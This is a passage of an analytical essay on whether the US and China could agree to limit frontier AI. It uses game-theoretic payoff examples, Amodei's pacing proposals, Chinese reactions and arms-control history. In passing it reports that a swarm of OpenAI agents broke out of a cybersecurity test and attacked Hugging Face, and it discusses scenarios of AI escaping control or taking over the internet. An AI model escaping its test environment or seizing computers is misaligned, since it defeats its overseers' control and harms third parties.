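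This is good evidence for part of the claim. Reagan turned down perhaps the largest arms reduction ever offered rather than restrict a program he believed in, though almost none of it existed yet. The INF Treaty succeeded later because it covered weapons he was willing to give up and the Soviets had become less worried about the program. Like that treaty, the 2026 understandings between Trump and Xi leave the disputed technology alone, though both countries gave up far less.

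But nobody feared that SDI would escape its operators' control, which is the kind of danger that would make a convinced state want to stop. Its critics feared that it would upset the nuclear balance or waste money. In the model's terms, *q* was close to zero for Reagan, and a government in that position should refuse a freeze whenever it expects to win. Reykjavik shows how a leader behaves when he sees a technology as a prize with no danger in it, and some American officials now speak about AI in roughly that way.

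In the 1980s President Reagan believed in missile defense while many scientists doubted it, whereas in 2026 the strongest believers in AGI work at the companies building it. Many of them have asked for the ability to slow down.

### What the believers have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

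The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately, which is a narrower request than a slowdown. They said they went to the government because every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter is easy to sign because it commits nobody to stop, but it still shows that many people who expect very powerful AI soon want limits to be available and think of those limits as international.

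In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed that those building AI seriously believe it could kill everyone, and estimated the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reprinted both posts.

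Hubinger's figure is an overall risk, whereas *q* is the chance of catastrophe if AGI decides the rivalry. For someone who puts the chance of decisive AGI at 60 percent, a 10 percent overall risk implies a *q* of one in six, the point at which the United States in the example stops preferring the race. Extinction is presumably much more than twice as bad as a Chinese victory, which would put Hubinger well past that point. Two Americans who agree on how soon AGI will come can therefore want opposite policies if one mainly fears a Chinese victory and the other mainly fears AGI itself.

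### Slowing down only as far as the lead allows

The most influential proposal from the industry came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a slower pace of AI development. Amodei was clearly convinced of AGI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had pointed out that AI could hardly produce one usable line of code four years earlier, and that it now wrote most of the code the big AI developers use.

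In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because people could learn too little about safety from the models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

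Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He committed Anthropic to taking the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

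Amodei's essay argued that American companies should slow only as much as is "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, a position that Shultz quotes and attacks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). If they slowed further, Amodei argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily, even if they kept control of their AI. He endorsed Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He also asked Washington for tighter chip controls, which he thought could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years (Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the essay more proof that the United States wants technological hegemony (Stan, *Beijing calls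 Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

In the model, a convinced leader might find this plan more attractive than a treaty. Suppose the United States slows just enough to halve *q*, from 0.1 to 0.05, while keeping its 70 percent chance of winning. Its expected payoff rises from 9.6 to 16.8, and it needs nothing from China. But if the delay lets China catch up and the American chance falls to 60 percent, the expected payoff drops to 5.4, which is worse than not slowing at all. Slowing is better only if the American chance stays above about 64 percent. A leader who starts from a *q* of 0.2 would accept the ten-point drop in exchange for halving the risk, but would do better still under a mutual freeze.

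In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wanted coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he praised the White House for the incident channel agreed in September.

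The essay is mainly about domestic legislation. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models. He also proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment. The gap between the two periods fits the complaint in the employees' letter about slowing alone. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei answered the objection that China would gain by saying the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

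Critics doubted both his motives and his picture of the rivalry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that an unregulated race is dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front benefits from rules that slow everyone and leave the order unchanged. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also responded favorably to the September essay, though neither was in front by Karpf's account, so self-interest cannot fully explain the support for it. Self-interest may explain why the heads of companies prefer a slowdown that protects a lead to one that gives it up.

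In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in the first essay. Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control, yet when he turns to China he assumes that it will obey whichever government owns it. The two positions are compatible if AI will probably obey but might not. Still, the more likely a loss of control is, the less a lead is worth to the country that holds it, and the weaker the reason to end a slowdown when the lead runs out. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead might tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

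The sharpest disagreement comes from people who expect AGI at least as soon as Amodei does. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenarios describe a very fast takeoff. The group supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they would gain little time. It estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day period would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

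Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The group therefore wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would have American companies resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

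Amodei and Lifland largely agree that AGI is coming, and both would have the United States slow down. They disagree about how many years of safety work the country needs and whether its lead over China is long enough to do it. If a year or two is enough, a United States convinced of AGI can do much of that work before China catches up, and has little reason to agree to limits with China. If the work takes many years, the United States cannot plausibly keep a long enough lead, so it needs China to show restraint too.

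## The case that the skeptical state would be exploited

If the American lead is too short for the safety work ahead, as Lifland's group believes, the United States needs China to hold back too. China could then demand substantial concessions, and its doubts about AGI would help it bargain. But those doubts could also lead it to accept far too little. If AGI does decide the rivalry, the United States will have gained much more than it gave up, whether or not it meant to take advantage of China.

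### The price China could ask

In the worked example, the United States values one-sided Chinese limits at 32.4, while China thinks it would give up only 5.4 by accepting them. Splitting the joint gain of 27 evenly requires a US payment of 18.9, which leaves each state 13.5 better off by its own estimate.

China might get more than half of the joint gain. Bargaining theory generally gives the larger share to the party that can more easily wait, and a government that expects AGI to settle the rivalry within a few years loses more from each month of talks than one that doesn't. If China won three quarters of the gain, the payment would rise to about 25.7.

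This advantage shrinks if Washington can make waiting worse for China. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in the National Security Council under President Biden, wants it to do so. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit, he put China eight months behind the United States and argued that much tighter export controls could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months. If the Chinese government saw a wide and growing gap and regarded American AI as a profound threat, it would then want talks that put even modest limits on the United States. McGuire accepts that China would have little leverage in those talks.

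But the government McGuire describes is no longer skeptical, at least about AI as a weapon. A longer American lead frightens Beijing only to the extent that Beijing thinks the lead matters. Pressuring a government that still doubts AGI may do more to annoy it than to reduce its demands.

### If the American estimate is right

China gains 13.5 only if it is right about AGI. Under the limits, China loses 54 points in a world where AGI decides the rivalry, so its true result from the deal is 18.9 − 54*p*, where *p* is now the correct probability of such a world. The US result is the same number with the opposite sign.

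| Correct chance that AGI decides the rivalry | China's result | American result |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 13.5 | −13.5 |
| 0.20 | 8.1 | −8.1 |
| 0.35 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.60 | −13.5 | 13.5 |

If the American estimate is correct, the deal leaves China 13.5 worse off. China could reduce that loss by bargaining harder, but it could not eliminate the loss in any deal that still benefits the United States. At a payment of 25.7, China would lose about 6.7 by the American estimate. It would break even only at a payment of 32.4, which would give Washington no reason to sign.

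The table also shows that the United States could be the one to give up too much. But the Chinese position seems more dangerous for two reasons. First, the United States could recover from wasting some tariff relief, while China might not recover from falling permanently behind in a decisive technology. Second, the convinced side may know more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that progress is faster in the United States, so people in its laboratories may see more dangerous things than people in Chinese ones (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*).

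People close to a technology can also be too impressed by it. Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the science fiction American developers read when young has deeply shaped their ideas about AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told him that Americans fit every new development into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders judge the evidence without assuming that conclusion. So the American estimate probably reflects both better access to the evidence and a stronger prior belief that AGI is approaching, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributes.

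A generous offer is itself evidence about AGI, so China should refuse 18.9 if the offer convinces it that the chance of decisive AGI is above 35 percent. Chinese state media already reason this way about American pressure. In its *News Analysis* (2026), published on 27 November, Xinhua asked why anyone would work so hard to contain China's AI industry if it were only a speculative bubble. Containment is weak evidence about AGI in particular, since a country might restrict chips for military or commercial reasons alone. A large payment for a ban on frontier training would be harder to explain by anything other than an expectation of AGI.

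### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Economists usually approve of a deal that every party prefers to no deal. The Pareto principle holds more generally that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), written in 1997, the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued that a shared preference has no moral authority when people hold it for different reasons, a situation he called "spurious unanimity". Even perfectly rational people can all favor the same uncertain option while differing in their probabilities and values.

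An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Their agreement does not make the war mutually beneficial. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a milder example. Some voters favor an amendment and others oppose it, and both groups believe that more than two thirds of the electorate agrees with them. They would unanimously support a two-thirds majority rule because each group expects to win under it.

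*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) turned this worry into a test. It compares two trades. In the first, two people swap an apple for a banana because their tastes differ. An onlooker has no reason to object, since neither can be mistaken about what they like. In the second, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. Each bets a dollar and expects to gain. The mathematics is the same as in the fruit swap, but Ann and Bill cannot both be right about the odds.

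A deal passes their test if all the parties prefer it given their own beliefs, and if there is some shared belief under which they would all prefer it. The parties may disagree, as long as the deal does not depend on their disagreement. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of Agnes, who has an idea for a company and puts its chance of success at 90 percent but does not want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30 percent and funds her anyway for half the profit. The deal would make sense to both of them if they agreed on 90 percent, because it moves the risk to someone willing to bear it.

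The one-sided deal in the worked example is effectively a bet on AGI, and it fails the test. As the table shows, if the two governments agreed on the probability of AGI, one would gain exactly what the other lost, whatever that probability was.

Real limits might reduce the chance of catastrophe, *q*, as well as move the chance of victory from one state to the other. If they halved *q* to 0.05, an even split of the larger joint gain would give China about 23.2. If both governments put the chance of decisive AGI at 40 percent, both would gain, so this deal passes the test. But if the correct figure were the American 60 percent, China would lose about 6.3. The test identifies deals that are only bets, but passing it does not guarantee that the skeptical state will end up better off.

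A mutual freeze can be far easier to agree on. When *q* is 0.2, both states prefer it to the race without any payment, however unlikely they think decisive AGI is. China's gain from the freeze is 72*p*, so the more it had underestimated AGI, the more it would benefit.

Some economists would reject the distinction between apples and oil. Gilboa and colleagues accept as coherent the view that probabilities only describe what people choose, so that differences in belief deserve the same respect as differences in taste. They find it unhelpful because people do argue about probabilities and change them when they learn more. They did not propose forbidding trades that fail their test. In an interview with the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015), Gilboa said they wanted to give reasons for rethinking the standard analysis. Their argument matters more to an adviser or a third country than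 to the parties themselves. It implies that two signatures on a restraint agreement are not enough to show that both countries benefit, but a Chinese leader who is sure of the low estimate may still sign willingly.

Governments are seldom that sure. Gilboa and Samuelson later suggested in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test might be too narrow for people who do not attach a single probability to an uncertain event. In the example, uncertainty makes the one-sided deal look worse to China. Suppose its leaders thought the chance of decisive AGI could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent and wanted to protect themselves against the worst case. At 60 percent, the race would be worth −33.6 to them, and the one-sided deal with a payment of 18.9 would be worth −47.1. Accepting limits for cash increases China's exposure to AGI, so cautious leaders would ask for the full 32.4.

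Agreeing on a range of forecasts might not help. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who accept the same set of probabilities and still reach a spurious consensus.

### A promise to share the winnings

The United States could protect China by promising to share the wealth, the medicines or the technology itself if AGI turns out to matter. But the difference in beliefs that makes the deal attractive also makes this promise a poor way to compensate China. If the United States promised 10 points, due only if AGI decides the rivalry, it would expect to give up 6, while China would expect to receive 1. Both would rather settle in tariff relief now.

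To protect China fully, the United States would have to promise it 54, the amount China loses in the decisive world. That would lower the expected US payoff by 32.4, the whole US gain from the deal. A promise of 27 would halve the joint gain to 13.5. Each point of compensation removes half a point of joint gain, because insuring China against being wrong cancels part of the bet.

An earn-out in the sale of a company works because the later payment goes to the seller, who believes it will come. In an agreement to limit frontier AI, the later payment would go to the skeptical state, which doubts it will come. Negotiators would have to promise that state money now to make use of the belief gap, but money later to protect it from exploitation.

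The promise would also be hard to enforce. By the time the payment fell due, the United States would have the decisive advantage that triggered it, and China, no longer able to threaten the United States, could hardly force it to keep its word. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share missile defenses, which would have been much less valuable than AGI. If Chinese leaders thought there was a 50% chance that Washington would keep its word, the promise of 10 points would be worth half a point to them.

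It would help somewhat if the agreement called for payment earlier, when AI systems passed some published measure of ability and China could still retaliate. China might also think this more likely than decisive AGI, and so value the promise more. But the measure would have to be hard to dispute, and American laboratories might be the only ones able to tell whether a model had passed it.

### Costs that outlast the agreement

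The example treats limits as taking away China's 30 percent chance of winning and leaves open whether China could get it back. Suppose Chinese leaders change their minds about AGI after a few years and leave the agreement, keeping the 18.9 they have received. If the American estimate of 60 percent is correct, they come out ahead only if they recover more than about 42 percent of the chance they gave up. A review or exit clause would let China legally train large models again, but it could not restore the people and skills needed to do it well.

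The skeptical state would probably lose researchers first. Those who want to work on the strongest models would have reason to move to the United States or into applied work, and a team that has split up is slow to rebuild. Experience would be harder to replace, because laboratories learn much of what they know about very large training runs by doing them and fixing what goes wrong.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made a related argument at a press conference in Shanghai in September. He suggested that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive the risks American laboratories report because the Americans have far more computing power. According to Stan's account, he said Chinese developers may therefore need to "speed up their pace" until they can feel those risks too, though he added that development and risk management need a balance. Huawei makes AI chips and would profit from faster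 development, but Xu's argument still points to a serious problem with restraint by a skeptical state. If only people at the frontier can see how powerful or dangerous AI has become, a country that agrees to stay behind may not learn that its low estimate was wrong until it is too late to change course.

A country that mostly follows others in AI might lose less by accepting limits. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and hope to build on the results. Limits that left this ability intact would set China back fewer years if it later resumed development. But a follower needs computing power and other companies' advances to build on. McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing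 power in 2026 as American companies would have, and Washington is trying to stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. Washington would also offer less in return for limits that China could easily undo.

### How China answered the slowdown proposals

No one in 2026 publicly offered China the deal in the example. Chinese officials and experts were responding instead to Amodei's September essay, which paired a slowdown with tighter controls on chips for China. Many saw it as an attempt to take advantage of China. The Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script".

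Stan's report on the Chinese response quoted three researchers, who gave their reasons. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, observed that Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

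Two days later the Global Times published a blunter version, Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. In it, the telecommunications expert Ma Jihua says that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants "everyone else to slow down", and predicts that "No company will actually slow down." That prediction has not held up. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that on 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". But six weeks is short compared with an eight-month lead, and the delay does little to rebut the charge that the leaders want to stay ahead.

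The best evidence on how firm these refusals were comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found more skepticism than rejection among Chinese technologists and policy experts. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the wider community is in no way embracing pacing.

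They also describe something close to a natural experiment. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies said publicly that safety might require a slower pace. Mainstream Chinese media gave this some coverage, but it drew no official statements and started no major policy debate. The harsh response came in September, when Amodei combined a similar idea with export controls and a warning about the Chinese Communist Party. The official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Americans talk about China, and editorials accused Amodei of wanting to hold Chinese companies back and use the lead to write global rules without China. China Daily also criticized Americans for treating AI as an "existential, winner-take-all contest", as a skeptical state would be expected to do. The comparison suggests that the terms offended Beijing more than the idea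 of pacing did, but it is not conclusive, because Amodei's essay was also much more prominent than the earlier statements and official silence in July did not mean that Beijing agreed with them.

On December 2, Chinese experts debated the new essays by Amodei and Altman at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's report from the next day. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called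 for mandatory reporting of incidents.

Gao did leave room for some restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such a rule could apply equally to both countries and would address part of what worries Amodei. But it might work badly in practice. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. The panelists agreed that the industry is already dealing with AI that helps to build its successors, and they saw scope for cooperation with Washington on safety. They are advisers and academics, so their remarks show which ideas are respectable in Beijing but do not commit the government.

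### Arms control and the equal ceiling

Chinese suspicion of arms control predates AI. According to McGuire, leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They have also claimed that Soviet concessions to the United States weakened the Soviet Union's strategic position and contributed to its decline. McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI capabilities the same way. He writes that at the 2024 Geneva talks, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

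McGuire, who argues for maximum pressure on China, summarizes the strategists' view without naming them. History gives that view some support, since the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles under the INF Treaty as the United States did. But explanations of the Soviet decline usually give more weight to a stagnant economy and the cost of the arms race, and arms control reduced that cost.

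China has also accepted a limit that favored its rivals. When it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it had conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so it gave up the chance to collect as much test data. American officials have since accused China of testing secretly, which it denies. However, the ban was formally the same for every country, including the United States.

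That formal equality may be essential to an AI treaty. In China's official history, foreign powers humiliated the country for a century because it was technologically backward, and the Communist Party bases much of its claim to rule on having ended that weakness. Any Chinese leader would find it very hard to defend a treaty that let American models grow stronger while holding Chinese ones at a lower level, however much China was paid to accept it. Salib reached the same conclusion about permanent second place.

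An equal ceiling would also protect China if it has underestimated AGI, because it would then benefit more from a freeze. The United States would find the ceiling harder to accept, because a limit at the level of today's best models would leave Chinese developers room for roughly eight months of further progress, by McGuire's estimate of how far they trail.

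## The case that agreement needs shared expectations

An equal ceiling would protect China if its doubts about AGI proved wrong, but it would also bind the United States. In the worked example, with the chance of catastrophe *q* at 0.1, a permanent freeze leaves the United States 9.6 points worse off than the race, and a skeptical China gains too little to make up the loss. Some people conclude that China's skepticism is the obstacle to agreement, because a Chinese government that expected AGI and feared it would have its own reason to want both countries to stop.

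*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting AI development in stages, but judged that the governments involved, including China's, were not yet worried enough to agree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of fear leading to agreement. The treaty's members believed so strongly that nuclear war would be unacceptable that they accepted inspections they might otherwise have refused as costly or intrusive. Shared fear may have made the treaty possible, but its limits are very unequal. Five countries may keep nuclear weapons and need not admit inspectors, while the others gave up the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

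### What changes as China becomes convinced

Suppose the American estimate that AGI will decide the rivalry stays at 0.6 and China's rises. The joint gain from limits on China alone shrinks, while the joint gain from a mutual freeze grows:

| China's probability | Joint gain if only China accepts limits | Joint gain from a mutual freeze |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 27.0 | −4.0 |
| 0.2 | 21.6 | 1.6 |
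| 0.3 | 16.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.4 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 18.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | 24.0 |

The freeze becomes worthwhile when China's estimate passes about 0.17, and it becomes better than the one-sided deal at about 0.38. China seems likely to refuse any unequal treaty, in which case no deal is available below 0.17.

The direction of payment also changes, because Washington would pay Beijing for limits on China alone, but Beijing would have to pay Washington for a freeze. At 0.6 China gains 33.6 from a freeze, so any payment between 9.6 and 33.6 leaves both countries better off. Beijing could hardly be seen paying a country it accuses of seeking hegemony, though trade concessions might serve the same purpose.

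Sharing the same expectations of AGI is not enough to make a freeze worthwhile. When both governments hold the same estimate *p*, the United States' expected gain from the race and China's expected loss cancel out. The joint gain from a freeze then comes only from avoiding a catastrophe in which each country would lose 200, so it equals 400 × *p* × *q*. That is 24 if both put *p* at 0.6 and only 4 if both put it at 0.1. If each country also lost 3 points of ordinary benefits under the freeze, the joint gain would fall to 18 in the first case and become a loss of 2 in the second. Two governments that were sure of AGI but saw no danger in it would gain nothing from a freeze.

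### Sharing the prize before anyone has won it

Convinced governments might also agree because neither knows who will win. Forethought's March 2026 paper on early agreements is about deals of this kind, which don't depend on the parties disagreeing about the odds. Its main example is the race that leaves the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1.

The paper values resources on a logarithmic scale, so 10,000 units are worth 4, 100 units are worth 2 and a single unit is worth 0. At even odds the race is worth 2, so each state would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead. An equal split would give each state 5,000.

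As the likely winner becomes clear, the favorite demands more and the gain from sharing shrinks. The same formula gives these figures, including a row for the 70 percent American chance used in the worked example:

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.70 | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
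| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The United States would accept an equal split until its chance of winning passed about 92 percent.

Delay reduces the joint gain on average, even though nobody knows which way the odds will move. Starting from 0.7, a move to 0.9 removes about 3,300 units of joint gain, while an equally large move to 0.5 adds only about 450. Forethought's calculations imply that the trailing state should want a deal early and the leader has some reason to hold out, though the trailing state could offer the leader a larger share to settle now. China would therefore have to become convinced while the race was still open, because most of the gain would be gone if it became convinced only after the United States had pulled far ahead.

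A shared deal can fail if both governments are overconfident about winning. If each put its chance of winning at 95 percent, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units available, so no split would satisfy both. At 90 percent each, an agreement would still be possible, but only barely. Disagreement about whether AGI matters, by contrast, makes a one-sided deal easier to reach.

The argument also depends heavily on the logarithmic scale. If each state cared only about how much it had relative to the other, one's gain would be the other's loss at every possible split, so sharing would create no value. Rivals that fear domination probably care about both how much they have and how much they have relative to each other. Holding the winner to its promise to share would also require enforcement that does not yet exist.

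### Whether self-interest favors a moratorium

Several papers argue that states would choose restraint out of self-interest if they understood the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND Corporation, 2025) uses a game to show when this could be true. In the game, two countries each choose cautious or accelerated development. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but imposes the same risk on both.

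If the expected reward for accelerating against a cautious rival outweighs the risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both may end up worse off. If the risk outweighs the reward, mutual caution becomes stable because neither country wants to create the danger. Mutual racing also remains stable, because a country cannot escape the danger by slowing down if its rival is already racing. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how both governments weigh the risk against the reward, and on whether they can verify each other's restraint.

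The same test applies to the freeze in the worked example. Suppose one country could cheat in secret and be certain to win if AGI proved decisive. In that case it would expect (1 − *q*) × 100 − *q* × 200 from cheating, against zero for keeping its word. Cheating is the better choice as long as *q* is below one third. Above that, each country would keep the freeze if it trusted the other to do so. If a catastrophe were ten times as bad as losing to the rival, the threshold would fall to one in eleven. The probability that AGI will be decisive has no effect on the threshold, so two governments could both be certain that it will be and still face a prisoner's dilemma.

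*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state that believes AGI is powerful enough to race for should also greatly fear both AGI and the race. An AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. To give a decisive advantage, its abilities would have to grow very quickly, leaving little time to develop controls. A nuclear-armed rival might attack data centers to avoid losing its deterrent, and whoever controlled the system at home could overpower their own government.

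In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 points to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even very imperfect inspections could be enough. But the result depends on these values. A government that valued racing alone more than mutual restraint would race even if it was certain its rival would hold back.

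Their second example shows the effect of mistrust. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will go ahead. They would hold back only if they thought China less than 10 percent likely to build it. Inspections could persuade them of that, but so could Chinese indifference. Katzke and Futerman accept that if America's rivals had not "woken up" to superintelligence, the United States would have no reason to race. That is true of a state that wants only security, as they assume. But a state that wanted supremacy might see an inattentive rival as the easiest to beat.

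Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control must be before a pause serves each country's interests. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. Under their formulas, if two equal rivals compete for a winner-takes-all prize with little uncertainty, a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At about 8.9 times as bad, each would pause even if the other raced.

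In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country with a 70 percent chance of winning would join a mutual pause at about 0.55 times, but the trailing country would not join until about 2.6 times, and below that both race. Someone still builds superintelligence safely after the pause, and the leader keeps its 70 percent chance. In the worked example, by contrast, the leader is reluctant because a permanent freeze takes away its likely victory. The result from Roussel and colleagues supports a slower and safer race, which is much closer to what Amodei proposed in 2026 than to a lasting ban.

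They also find that more uncertainty makes a pause easier. Doubling their uncertainty measure lowers the threshold for equal rivals from 1.6 to about 0.8. They interpret this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, which would count against the claim that shared conviction helps. In their formulas, however, one country always succeeds, and a higher value only reduces how much a lead or a willingness to cut corners improves a country's odds of winning. The measure is closer to uncertainty about who will win, which is what makes Forethought's deals possible.

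The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so official concern can also fall. The paper leaves the effect of differing beliefs to future work.

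Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue for restraint partly by questioning how much a country would gain from winning the race. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race have in mind. Each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the side that holds back gets 0. They lower the points for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, including war, misuse and loss of control. They then lower the points for racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. A rival could steal the leading model, sabotage data centers, or stay close enough behind that no single advance would overwhelm it.

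Racing against a restrained rival now yields the same as restraint, while racing against a racing rival still yields 1 instead of 0. On these numbers, a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the figures as rough rankings and look to inspections and penalties to make cheating less attractive. They take no position on racing against a country that is certain to race, but argue that no country is certain to, and that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race.

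If they are right, the beliefs that would most help a moratorium are that AGI is very dangerous and that being first would not bring lasting domination. Katzke and Futerman accept that being first would bring lasting domination, so their case for restraint needs the danger to be correspondingly greater. If the Chinese government came to believe in AGI, it might accept both the danger and the promise of domination, or mainly the promise of domination.

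### How shared belief could speed up the race

In 2024, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the arms-race view. He argued that governments convinced enough of AGI to take its risks seriously would also see that military and economic dominance was at stake.

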